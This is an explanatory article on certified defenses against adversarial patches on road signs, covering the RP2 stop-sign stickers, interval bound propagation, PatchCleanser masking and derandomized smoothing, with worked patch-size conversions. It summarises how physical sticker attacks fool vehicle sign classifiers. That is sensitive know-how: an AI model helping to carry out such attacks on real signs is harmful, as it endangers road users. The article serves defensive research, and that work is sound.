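# Certified defenses against adversarial patches on road signs and scenes

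## What a patch attack is and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, such as a sticker on a stop sign, that makes a camera-based perception model give a wrong output. The attacker needs no access to the vehicle or its software, because the camera photographs the pattern along with the rest of the scene. A certified defense is a way of running the model that comes with a proof that, for some images, no patch up to a stated size can change the output. Most of these defenses protect image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

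Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration on a road sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They used an algorithm called RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations) to compute a pattern, printed it as black and white stickers meant to pass for street art, and put the stickers on a real stop sign. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving toward it at no more than 20 miles per hour. They cropped the sign from every tenth frame and ran the crops through a classifier trained on 17 common types of American sign. The classifier labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames, but labelled a clean stop sign correctly in every sampled frame. A second classifier, trained on a German sign dataset with American stop signs swapped in, failed in 87.5% of frames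 against stickers computed for it.

The sticker attack was easier because Evtimov and colleagues knew the classifier's weights when they computed the pattern, and because they cropped each sign by hand to match the images the algorithm had worked from. With a pseudo-random crop that still held most of the sign, the first classifier gave a wrong label 90% of the time, and the attackers' chosen label 70% of the time on average. Production cars are even harder to attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) saw no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations they tried on commercial vehicles.

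Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the patch idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They placed a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, which changed a classifier's output from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%.

### Why a small region can decide the output

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A neural network classifier passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Units in the early layers depend on a few neighbouring pixels and respond to things like edges. Units in later layers combine those responses, so they depend on larger areas. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

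A network that adds up evidence from across a picture may not limit how much any one part can contribute. Suppose it adds up evidence from 49 positions across a stop sign. Each of 45 positions gives 2 points for "stop" and none for anything else. A patch covers the other four, and because the attacker tuned its pixels against the network's weights, each of those gives 50 points for "Speed Limit 45". The totals are 90 for "stop" and 200 for "Speed Limit 45", so the network misreads the sign even though the patch covers only 8% of the positions. Something like this happens in practice. *PatchGuard* (2020), a paper on one of the early certified defenses, reports that images carrying a patch tend to produce unusually large internal scores.

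Real networks are in a worse position than the example, where the patch at least stayed in its four places. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey written for the vehicle security community, point to the receptive field, which is the area of the image that can affect one internal feature. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, it measures 483 by 483 pixels. The usual input is only 224 by 224, so a patch in one corner can in principle disturb features everywhere. (The area with real influence is much smaller than the theoretical one, as the survey also notes.)

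Brown and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they believed but did not test. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a network must learn during training which item stands out most. An optimised patch can stand out more than any real object. The two accounts are compatible, and certified defenses mostly address the first, either by limiting how many features or predictions a patch can reach or by removing the patch before the classifier runs.

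### The attacker in the proof

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give the version that most work on classifiers uses. Let $x$ be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let $r$ be a grid of the same width and height, with 0 at every pixel the attacker controls and 1 everywhere else, and let $R$ be the collection of regions the attacker may choose from. The attacker can turn $x$ into any image in the set

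$$A(x) = \{\, r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot x' \;:\; r \in R,\; x' \text{ any image} \,\}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original picture outside the region. The second fills the region with whatever the attacker likes.

The collection $R$ is the patch bound, which sets the size, shape and number of patches that the guarantee covers. In most published results it is one square of a stated size, anywhere on the image. The bound also covers a smaller or irregular patch that fits inside such a square, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. It does not cover two separate squares, a square one pixel wider than stated, or any change outside the square, such as a shadow across the whole sign. Several stickers on one sign, as in the RP2 experiment, count as one patch only if a single allowed square encloses them all.

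Inside the region, the attacker can use colours that a printer can't reproduce and patterns that would stop working if the angle or light changed. The attacker also has the model's weights, knows which defense is running and with what settings, and picks the patch's position after seeing the image. Evtimov and colleagues justify a similarly strong assumption by Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows how it works. They add that an attacker without the model can often build a close substitute by probing it.

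### Why testing is not enough

An empirical defense has been tested against particular attacks, with no proof that it resists others. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a general survey, makes the same distinction and describes a certified defense as one that holds within a mathematically provable bound, whatever the attack.

The difference matters in practice. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of two empirical defenses that had looked good. One, Local Gradient Smoothing, dims the parts of an image where neighbouring pixel values change sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier with this defense kept 78% accuracy under a standard attack with a 42×42-pixel patch. When Chiang and colleagues changed the attack to search for patches that still worked after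 smoothing, accuracy fell to 14%, and to 3% with a 60×60 patch. The other defense, Digital Watermarking, blanks out dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive. When the attack took this defense into account, accuracy fell from 56% to 13% with the smaller patch. In these tests the attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image.

So the 78% had measured the weakness of the attack. A defender could patch the hole and test again, but the same problem would return with the next attack, because the goal contains the words "for every". Write $D$ for the defended model and $y$ for the correct label. The requirement is

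$$D(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x).$$

Even for a tiny image, the set of possible patches is very large. A 5×5 colour patch has 75 numbers, each with 256 possible values, which gives about $10^{180}$ patterns. On a 32×32 image, the patch can sit in 784 positions. No test can try more than a tiny fraction of these combinations, and a search that finds no successful patch may just have been poorly designed.

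Testing gives only an upper limit on a model's accuracy under attack, since a better attack may lower it, while a proof gives a lower limit. Chiang and colleagues report both for their own defense on small photographs with a 5×5 patch. The model classified 29.1% of images correctly under the attack they tried, and they could prove that it would classify 24.9% correctly under any patch of that size. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between these figures, allowing for sampling error, as they ran the attack on only 400 images. On the same task, the measured accuracy of Local Gradient Smoothing fell from 22% to 0.5% once the attacker took the defense into account.

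### Reading the two percentages

Published results for certified defenses usually include clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Suppose a defended model labels 95 of 100 test signs correctly when there is no attack, and the evaluator can prove for 70 of the 100 that the model will still give the correct label under every patch within the patch bound. The model's clean accuracy is 95%, and its certified accuracy is 70%.

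Of the 30 signs not certified as correct, the model already misclassifies five without a patch. It classifies the other 25 correctly, but there is no proof that a patch couldn't change the result. A working patch may exist for some of them, or the proof method may be too coarse to show that none does. Accuracy under the strongest attack is therefore between 70% and 95%. It cannot be above 95% because an attacker can leave every sign unchanged.

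The 70% applies only to labelled test images, because the certification procedure compares the model's predictions with the correct label, which isn't available on the road. *PatchCleanser* presents certified accuracy as an estimate of how robust the model will be in use and claims no guarantee for an individual image in the wild. The share of signs that would pass the check may also be quite different if those on a vehicle's route are dirtier or further away than the 100 in the test.

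Defenses also differ in what is proved about them. Certified recovery means that the model returns the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection means that a patch either fails to change the label or triggers an alarm. If the 70 signs carry a recovery guarantee, the vehicle gets "stop" for all 70, whatever the attacker prints. If they carry a detection guarantee, the attacker cannot cause a wrong label without triggering an alarm, but may be able to trigger the alarm on all 70 and leave the vehicle with no label. This matters less if a driver can read the sign after an alarm, but Xiang and colleagues point out that a driverless vehicle may have no human to fall back on. Detection is easier to prove than recovery, so a defense with 70% certified detection and one with 70% certified recovery are not equally strong.

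### The first patch certificate

Chiang and colleagues got the first certificate against patches by adapting interval bound propagation, a method that researchers had developed for faint changes spread over a whole image. The idea is to follow ranges of values through the network in place of single values. Fix one position for the patch. Every pixel inside it could be anything, so it gets the interval from 0 to 1. Every pixel outside keeps its own value, an interval of zero width. For a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, let $c$ be the midpoints of the incoming intervals and $h$ their half-widths. The outgoing intervals run from

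$$Wc + b - |W|h \quad \text{to} \quad Wc + b + |W|h.$$

For instance, a unit with weights 2 and −1 might receive one patch pixel, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and one ordinary pixel with the value 0.6. Its output must lie between −0.6 and 1.4. If the next step turns negative numbers into zero, the interval becomes 0 to 1.4 and is passed to the next layer. The final layer gives a lowest and a highest possible score for every label. If the lowest score for the correct label is above the highest score for every other label, no patch in that position can change the predicted label. The image is certified if this holds for every patch position.

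These intervals are usually too wide. If two units each copy the same patch pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the third unit's true value is always 0. The interval rule gives −1 to 1 because it treats the copies as if they could vary separately. The excess width builds up from layer to layer. It never produces a false certificate, but in an ordinary network it would prevent so many valid ones that the method would be useless. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks on the worst-case margins between the interval scores, which favors weights that keep the intervals narrow.

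Training was slow because each patch position needs its own pass through the network. Including every position at every step would have taken almost 15 days for the largest model, while using 20 random positions per step took about 15 hours. Certification still checked every position, so sampling positions during training did not weaken the proof.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, the best model reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy against a 5×5 patch (2.4% of the pixels). Comparison tables in *PatchGuard* and *PatchCleanser* list the second figure as 30.8%. The same architecture gets about 89% clean accuracy with normal training, so certified training lowered clean accuracy by about 40 points. Chiang and colleagues trained the model on square patches but also certified it against other shapes of about 25 pixels. Certified accuracy was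 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for the worst of the rectangles, some of which were slightly larger than the square.

They wrote that the method was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet", and both comparison tables list it as computationally infeasible on that dataset. It is now of historical interest. In 2021 PatchCleanser reached 98.7% clean and 89.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a patch of the same size, by covering parts of the image and comparing the classifier's predictions. The defense by Chiang and colleagues is the only one listed in Xiang and colleagues' 2023 survey that uses bound propagation.

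## Setting the patch size the guarantee must cover

An attacker cuts a sticker to a size in centimetres, while a certificate gives its patch bound in pixels or as a percentage of the image. Anyone who deploys a certified defense has to convert one into the other before running a proof. Let $w$ be the width of the sticker, $W$ the width of the real scene that fits into the classifier's image, and $n$ the width of that image in pixels. The sticker is then

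$$p = n \cdot \frac{w}{W}$$

pixels wide.

A vehicle crops a detected sign out of the camera frame and passes the crop to a sign classifier. If a stop sign 75 cm wide exactly fills the crop and the classifier takes images of 224×224 pixels, each pixel covers about 0.33 cm of the sign's width. The "2%" patch in published results is 32×32 pixels, one seventh of the image's width, so the matching sticker is 10.7 cm wide, roughly the size of a drinks coaster. The percentages refer to area, so they make a patch sound smaller than it looks on the sign. The table converts the patch sizes for which *PatchCleanser* (Xiang et al.) reports results.

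| Patch bound | Side in pixels | Share of the crop | Side on a 75 cm sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 0.96% | 7.4 cm |
| 2% | 32 | 2.0% | 10.7 cm |
| 3% | 39 | 3.0% | 13.1 cm |
| 64 pixels | 64 | 8.2% | 21.4 cm |
| 112 pixels | 112 | 25% | 37.5 cm |

These figures assume that the sticker's edges line up with the pixel grid, which they rarely do. A sticker 32 pixels wide usually overlaps 33 columns, so a 32-pixel bound is guaranteed to cover only stickers up to 31 pixels wide, or 10.4 cm.

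A wider crop margin also makes the same pixel bound cover a larger sticker, but it leaves fewer pixels for the sign. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) left a 10% margin on each side when they cropped signs for a classifier in *REAP*, a benchmark that renders patches onto photographs of real road signs. With that margin, the crop around a 75 cm sign spans 90 cm, and 32 pixels correspond to 12.9 cm.

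American stop signs are 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, depending on the road. All three sizes fill the crop equally, so a 15 cm sticker is about 28 pixels wide on the largest sign and 55 on the smallest. The smallest sign on the vehicle's route should therefore set the bound.

### Sign crops and full camera frames

As a car approaches a sign, the sign and the patch on it grow together in the camera's view. The vehicle rescales every crop of the sign to the same size, so the patch's share of the crop stays fixed. Object detectors and lane-finding models usually take the whole frame as input, so the patch fills more of it as the car gets closer.

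For a simple camera without lens distortion, an object of width $w$ at distance $d$ appears $f w / d$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose the camera produces frames of 1920×1080 pixels and sees 60 degrees from left to right. Then $f = 960 / \tan 30^\circ$, or about 1,663 pixels. For the sign and sticker in the example, this gives:

| | At 40 m | At 10 m |
|---|---|---|
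| Width of the 75 cm sign | 31 pixels | 125 pixels |
| Width of the 10.7 cm sticker | 4.5 pixels | 17.8 pixels |
| Sticker's share of the full frame | 0.001% | 0.015% |
| Sticker's share of the sign crop | 2.0% | 2.0% |

At a quarter of the distance, a sticker fills sixteen times as much of the frame, so a full-frame bound has to hold at the shortest distance where the model's output still matters.

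The same percentage also covers more pixels in a full frame than in a crop. In this camera's frame, a 2% square is 204 pixels wide, enough to hide the entire sign at any distance beyond about 6 m. No defense could guarantee to read a stop sign if the attacker may cover all of it. A full-frame bound for sign stickers therefore has to be far below 2%, and copying the figure from a paper on classifiers will produce a guarantee that is either useless or impossible.

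D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, measured the effect of distance with a small-scale test car and a printed stop sign. At 0.30 m, their three patch sizes filled 6.3%, 10.7% and 14.2% of the frame. By the formula above, the largest would fill only about 1.6% at 0.90 m. At 0.30 m, the large optimised patches lowered the detector's confidence in "stop", initially 0.78, by 0.32 to 0.36. At 0.90 m, they lowered it by no more than 0.013. A bound calculated for a distant sign would therefore miss the worst case, which occurred when the patch filled more of the frame.

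Some of that drop came from covering part of the sign, not from the optimised patterns. At 0.30 m, a plain white square of the large size lowered confidence by 0.27, and a black one by 0.23.

### Stickers in published attacks

The RP2 experiment used a real stop sign close in size to the one in the example. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) give its height as 76 cm in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, a revised version of the RP2 paper. To decide where the stickers should go, they first computed a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that pushed the changes into a few places. They then recomputed the pattern, restricted to those places.

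The weak spots on a sign need not be next to each other, and one attack used a set of separate black and white stickers. A single square that covers two 5 cm stickers near the top and bottom edges of a sign must be almost as tall as the sign, even though the stickers together cover less than 1% of the crop. The natural bound for such a layout is several small patches, one per sticker.

The patches in REAP are larger, and Hingun and colleagues state their dimensions in inches. They treat a stop sign as 91.5 cm wide, the middle of the three American sizes. If that sign fills a 224-pixel crop, the patches convert as follows:

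- The small patch, 10×10 inches, is 62 pixels wide and fills 7.7% of the crop. A 64-pixel bound just holds it, allowing for misalignment with the pixel grid.
- The medium patch, 10×20 inches, measures about 62×124 pixels. It fits a square bound only if the square is more than half as wide as the crop.
- The large layout has two 10×20-inch patches and fills 31% of the crop. It needs a bound for two large rectangles.

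Even the small patch has almost four times the area of a 2% patch. Hingun and colleagues included the large layout because two earlier attacks on stop-sign detectors used patches of about that size. Without a patch, three undefended detectors missed or mislabelled between 4% and 19% of the signs. The small patch raised those rates by 11 to 18 percentage points, while the large layout raised them to between 50% and 73%. The benchmark had no patch smaller than 10 inches, so it has no measurements for stickers of the size most certificates cover.

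Other work on traffic signs assumes an intermediate patch size. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) redesign the symbols and colours on signs to make them harder to attack. Their physical attacker controls a patch covering about 5% of the image. A square of that area is 50 pixels wide, or 16.8 cm on the 75 cm sign. A guarantee for one moderately sized square would cover both this patch and the small REAP patch, but the usual bounds of 1% to 3% cover neither.

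Many attackers cover the entire sign with a printed poster instead of using stickers. Of the six physical attacks on traffic signs that Wang and colleagues list, five used whole-sign posters and three used stickers (two used both). Eykholt and colleagues printed a stop sign with faint changes all over its face, and the classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in every test image.

A useful patch bound must exclude a poster that covers the whole sign. If attackers can change every pixel on the sign's face, they can make a stop sign look like an ordinary speed limit sign on the same post. A stop sign and a speed limit sign in front of the same background would then have the same set of attacked versions, so no classifier could label every attacked version of both signs correctly.

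A poster with only faint changes needs a different kind of guarantee, one that covers changes anywhere as long as each pixel changes by no more than a set amount. Hingun and colleagues suggest that future work study a mixed attacker, who can use a large patch but can change each pixel only by a limited amount.

### What a wider bound costs

A square bound fits some shapes badly. A strip of tape 30 cm long and 3 cm wide covers 1.6% of the crop in the example, less than a 2% patch. But a square that contains it must be 90 pixels wide and covers 16% of the crop. Covering long, thin shapes directly would avoid this extra area, and Xiang and colleagues tested this with PatchCleanser, their masking defense.

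Xiang and colleagues allowed the attacker any upright rectangle covering up to 1% of a 224×224 image, or at most 501 pixels. There are thousands of such shapes, from a line one pixel high across the full width to a square. Building masks for each would be impractical, so they found six larger rectangles such that every allowed shape fits inside at least one.

To see why six are enough, call the patch's height $a$ and its width $b$, so that $ab < 502$. A tall patch must be narrow. If $a$ is at least 13, for example, $b$ must be less than 502/13, so it can't exceed 38. The same step works for each range of heights:

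| Height of the patch | Largest possible width | Rectangle that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 224 | 5×224 |
| 6 to 12 | 83 | 12×83 |
| 13 to 23 | 38 | 23×38 |
| 24 to 39 | 20 | 39×20 |
| 40 to 84 | 12 | 84×12 |
| 85 to 224 | 5 | 224×5 |

The ranges include every possible height, so the six rectangles cover every allowed one. On the 75 cm sign, the first is a strip 1.7 cm high across the whole width, and the third measures 7.7×12.7 cm. Because there are only six, each has between 1.6 and 2.2 times the area that the attacker may use, so the masks hide more of the picture than any single patch would require.

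PatchCleanser's proof requires the classifier to predict correctly under any two members of the mask set together. To cover two patches, each member becomes a pair of masks, so that one pair hides both patches wherever they are. The classifier must then recognise the object with four masks applied instead of two. The computation also grows quickly, because the default 36 mask positions form 666 combinations of two and 82,251 combinations of four, allowing repeats.

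Xiang and colleagues ran both tests on 500 randomly chosen images from each of three datasets. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Patch bound | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| One 2% square | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
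| Two 1% squares | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 18.4 points lower when the patch could be any rectangle than when it was one square of the same area. Splitting a 2% patch into two separate squares lowered it by 17.4 points. With 500 images, each ImageNet figure has a sampling error of about ±4 points, so the losses are real but their exact size is uncertain. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and was slightly higher with the rectangles (85.4% against 84.2%), which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the larger number of masks.

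The losses were much smaller on ImageNette, at about 5 and 6 points. A road-sign classifier has far fewer labels than ImageNet's 1,000, and the LISA classifier in the RP2 experiment had only 17, so the losses for signs may be closer to ImageNette's. This is a guess, since none of the six datasets in the PatchCleanser paper is a road-sign dataset. The paper also covers no more than two patches. A layout of four stickers would require correct predictions under eight masks at once. According to the 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues, only a few defenses have shown non-trivial results against even two patches, or against a patch larger than 10% of the image.

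A defender who doesn't know the sticker's size can choose a generous estimate. To measure how overestimating affects accuracy, Xiang and colleagues kept the true patch at 32×32 pixels and built PatchCleanser's masks for larger and larger estimates, up to four times the patch's area. Clean accuracy barely changed, while certified accuracy fell gradually. They describe the impact as small, and even with the largest estimate, PatchCleanser did better than the earlier defenses.

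Calling the drop "small" seems generous. The certification check uses only predictions under the masks, which depend on the estimated patch size, not the true one. An estimate of four times the true area should therefore give the same certified accuracy as a true 64×64 patch. The paper reports 46.1% for that patch, compared with 62.1% when the estimate is correct. The defender therefore loses about 16 points on ImageNet by doubling the permitted width of the sticker, from 10.7 cm to 21.4 cm on the example sign. Covering two 1% squares instead would lose about the same, so the choice depends on which attacker seems more likely.

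### How a bound fails unnoticed

Certification uses clean, labelled photographs and a patch size the evaluator chooses, without testing any real stickers. If that size is wrong for the stickers people put on signs, the certified accuracy is still the same, so it doesn't reveal the error.

The simplest error is to underestimate the patch size. PatchCleanser's masks overlap just enough that at least one fully covers any patch of the estimated width. A patch one pixel wider can sit across two neighbouring masks so that neither covers all of it, and an attacker who knows the settings can choose that position. The uncovered strip may be too thin to change any prediction, but the proof no longer applies. Xiang and colleagues list this dependence on a prior estimate as a limitation of their method.

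Rotation can cause the same problem even when the sticker's measurements are correct. The bounds in the tables are for upright squares. If someone turns a square sticker of width $w$ by an angle $\theta$, the upright square that contains it has width

$$w(\cos\theta + \sin\theta).$$

Turning the 32-pixel sticker by 15 degrees increases the side of the smallest upright square that contains it to 39 pixels, and turning it by 45 degrees increases the side to 45 pixels. A certificate for 32-pixel squares therefore covers a square sticker turned by 45 degrees only if the sticker's sides are at most about 7.6 cm. The set of six rectangles has the same weakness because it covers only upright rectangles. For an irregular sticker, the assessor should measure the smallest upright square or rectangle that contains the whole outline at the worst angle the sticker might have, rather than the sticker's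 area.

### When the patch spreads past its edge

The proof assumes that every pixel outside the patch keeps its exact original value. Several ordinary processing steps between the sign and the classifier can break this assumption, and the effect of resizing is the easiest to calculate.

In the camera example, the sign is only 31 pixels wide at 40 m and the sticker 4.5. Depending on how it lines up with the grid, the sticker can touch six camera pixels in a row. Enlarging the crop to 224 pixels turns each camera pixel into about seven, so those six become 43. Bilinear interpolation, a common way to resize images, also mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which widens the affected region to about 50 pixels. Its area is then about two and a half times that of the nominal 32-pixel patch. At 10 m, where the camera records more detail, the affected region is only about 36 pixels wide.

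REAP's rendering method produces the same blending at the edge. Hingun and colleagues use bilinear interpolation to fit both a digital patch and its mask to each photographed sign, so the mask no longer contains only zeros and ones. Pixels along the border mix patch and sign. Under the proof's definition of the attacker, all of these pixels count as changed, so the bound has to include them.

Blur has a similar effect, because a lens that is slightly out of focus or a car that moves during the exposure spreads light from the sticker onto neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression can spread the change further. It divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each block as a whole, so a change to one pixel can alter the other 63. At 10 m, the example sticker can touch four blocks in a row, which span 32 camera pixels, or about 57 pixels in the enlarged crop.

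The changes outside the sticker are much weaker than those inside it, and the attacker can't set them freely. They may never be enough to flip a label, but a certificate for a 32-pixel patch doesn't cover them. The defender can restore the guarantee by treating every affected pixel as part of the patch. A 64-pixel bound would be wide enough for each of the resizing and compression examples at 10 m, and for resizing alone at 40 m, but it would reduce certified accuracy as described above. Heavy compression at 40 m would need a larger bound, since each block then covers a quarter of the sign's width.

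### When the patch moves the crop

A larger bound does not help if the sticker changes the crop itself. On a vehicle, a detector usually finds the sign first and draws a box around it, and the vehicle crops the image to that box. If the sticker makes the detector draw the box slightly to the left, almost every pixel in the crop changes, even those far from the sticker. The proof covers only changes within one small region of the clean sign's crop, so it does not apply to the image the classifier receives.

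The sticker may also change the size of the box. If it causes the detector to draw a box 60 cm wide on the 75 cm sign, the 10.7 cm sticker takes up 40 pixels in the crop instead of 32, which is also outside the bound.

The RP2 experiments suggest how much the crop matters, although the stickers did not control it. Eykholt and colleagues tested a classifier trained mostly on German signs. On hand-cropped images from stationary tests, it gave the attackers' chosen label 80% of the time. With pseudo-random crops, that rate fell to 60%, but the classifier gave a wrong label every time, so looser cropping changed which mistakes it made without protecting it.

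To close this gap, a defender would need a proven limit on how far a sticker can move or resize the detector's box, and a certificate for every crop within that limit. Otherwise the guarantee holds only for a crop the attacker cannot influence.

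## How derandomized smoothing certifies by voting over partial views

Interval bound propagation could certify defenses against patches only on very small images. To handle larger ones, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed derandomized smoothing in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. A classifier votes on a label for each of many partial copies of the image, and the most common label becomes the prediction. A patch can change only the votes of copies that contain some part of it, and the defender can count those copies without knowing the network's weights.

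Derandomized smoothing classifies an image using partial copies of it, called ablations. Each ablation keeps one vertical band of columns, perhaps four pixels wide, and hides everything else. In a 32×32 image, a band can start at any of the 32 columns, and one that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so there are 32 ablations. A neural network called the base classifier labels each ablation. Each label counts as one vote, and the defended model returns the label with the most votes.

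An ordinary classifier does badly on pictures that are seven-eighths blank, so Levine and Feizi trained the base classifier on ablations. For each training batch, they picked one random band position and hid everything outside that band in every image. They gave hidden pixels a special code so that the network could tell them from black ones.

Some bands contain only background and give little information about the object. Levine and Feizi therefore let the base classifier vote for every label whose score passes a threshold, so a band can produce no votes or several. The threshold helped most on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which many bands are completely black. It raised certified accuracy against a 5×5 patch from 22.2% to 53.2%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs it added less than one percentage point.

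### From random pixels to whole columns

The method's name refers to an earlier defense by Levine and Feizi against sparse attacks, in which the attacker may change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. That defense kept a few randomly chosen pixels and hid the others. There are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to keep 45 pixels of a 28×28 digit, too many to classify them all, so the defender estimated the vote shares from a random sample of 10,000 or more of these partial images. The certificate therefore held only with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

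A 5×5 patch is also a sparse attack on 25 pixels, so the older defense applies to it, but works badly. If the defender keeps 25 random pixels of a 32×32 image, the chance that at least one lies inside the patch is about 46%. The older certificate required the winning label's share of the votes to exceed 50% plus this chance, or about 96%. Keeping 50 pixels raises the chance to about 72%, so the required share exceeds 100% and no image can be certified. In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, this approach certified 13.3% of images when it kept 25 pixels.

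A band four pixels wide keeps 128 pixels, yet only 8 of the 32 possible bands overlap the patch. Keeping neighbouring pixels together helps because a patch's pixels are also neighbours, so a band that misses one of them often misses them all.

Using whole bands also removes the need for sampling, because there are only 32 ablations to classify and their votes can be counted exactly. To measure the benefit, Levine and Feizi compared exact counting with sampling for column smoothing on CIFAR-10. With each version using its best band width and each ablation voting only for its top label, exact counting certified 57.4% of images and sampling certified 50.4%.

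### Counting the votes a patch can change

Suppose the patch covers columns $i$ to $i + m - 1$ and each band is $s$ pixels wide. A band that starts at column $j$ ends at $j + s - 1$, so it touches the patch only if $j$ lies between $i - s + 1$ and $i + m - 1$. That range contains

$$\Delta = m + s - 1$$

starting positions. Every other ablation is the same, pixel for pixel, as it was before the attack, and so is its vote. In the worst case all $\Delta$ votes at risk belonged to the winner and the attacker moves them to the runner-up. The winner then loses $\Delta$ votes and the runner-up gains $\Delta$, which cuts the lead by $2\Delta$.

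Let $n_c(x)$ be the number of votes for label $c$. Levine and Feizi prove that no patch of width $m$ can change the prediction $c$ if

$$n_c(x) \ge \max_{c' \ne c}\left[\, n_{c'}(x) + \mathbf{1}_{c > c'} \,\right] + 2(m + s - 1).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}_{c > c'}$ accounts for ties, in which the model returns the lower-numbered label. It is 1 if the rival $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The winning label therefore needs a lead of at least $2\Delta$ votes over higher-numbered rivals and $2\Delta + 1$ over lower-numbered ones. The proof also works when the base classifier votes for several labels or none, because each ablation can still change any one label's count by at most one.

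Levine and Feizi got their best CIFAR-10 result against a 5-pixel patch with bands four pixels wide. The patch can then change up to 8 votes, so certification requires a lead of at least 16. If 24 bands vote "stop" and 8 vote "Speed Limit 45", the attacker can tie the vote at 16 each, and "stop" wins only if it has the lower class number. With 25 votes to 7, "stop" wins regardless of its class number.

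On a 224-pixel image with 25-pixel bands, a 32-pixel patch can change up to 56 votes, so the winning class needs a lead of 112, half the total. This setting comes from *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which requires a lead of strictly more than 112 so that ties never matter. Levine and Feizi's own ImageNet test used the same band width with a 42-pixel patch, which can change up to 66 votes and so requires a lead of 132.

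The formula also gives the largest patch width that a lead of $L$ votes can certify against, which is about $L/2 - s + 1$ pixels, ignoring the extra vote for ties. A stop sign that wins by 150 votes with 25-pixel bands is safe against patches up to 51 pixels wide, or 17 cm on the 75 cm sign. An assessor who revises the patch bound can therefore reuse the old vote counts.

The formula doesn't include the patch's height, so a certificate for a 32-pixel square also covers a 32-pixel-wide strip running the full height of the image, or several stickers placed one above the other within those columns. Wide patches are much harder to certify against. A vertical strip of tape 3 cm wide and 30 cm long covers about 9 columns of the 75 cm sign and puts 33 votes at risk. Laid horizontally, the same tape covers about 90 columns and puts 114 at risk. The required lead is then 228, but there are only 224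 votes, so no sign could be certified against it.

Square blocks treat height and width alike. An $s \times s$ block can start at any pixel, and a patch touches $(m + s - 1)^2$ of the blocks, which replaces $m + s - 1$ in the condition. On CIFAR-10 the best block was 12 pixels wide. A 5-pixel patch then touches 256 of 1,024 blocks, or a quarter of the votes, the same share as with four-pixel columns. Blocks certified 56.1% of the images, compared with 58.1% for columns, and needed 32 times as many ablations. Salman and colleagues later tried blocks on ImageNet with a much faster base classifier, and certified accuracy was up to 5 percentage points lower than with columns.

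The $2\Delta$ rule is stricter than necessary because it assumes that every vote under the patch belonged to the winner. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, describe a finer check, which several later defenses use. For each patch position, the defender gives the rival every vote within the patch's reach and checks whether the winner still leads. Suppose "stop" wins 23 to 9 on the 32-pixel image. Its lead of 14 fails the simple rule. But if the nine wrong votes are spread out so that every run of eight neighbouring bands contains at least two, a patch can convert at most six votes. "Stop" still wins by 17 to 15, so the finer check certifies it.

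### How wide a band should be

A wide band gives the base classifier more of the object to work with, but it also touches the patch from more positions. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a 5×5 patch:

| Band width | Votes at risk | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 77.7% | 54.1% |
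| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

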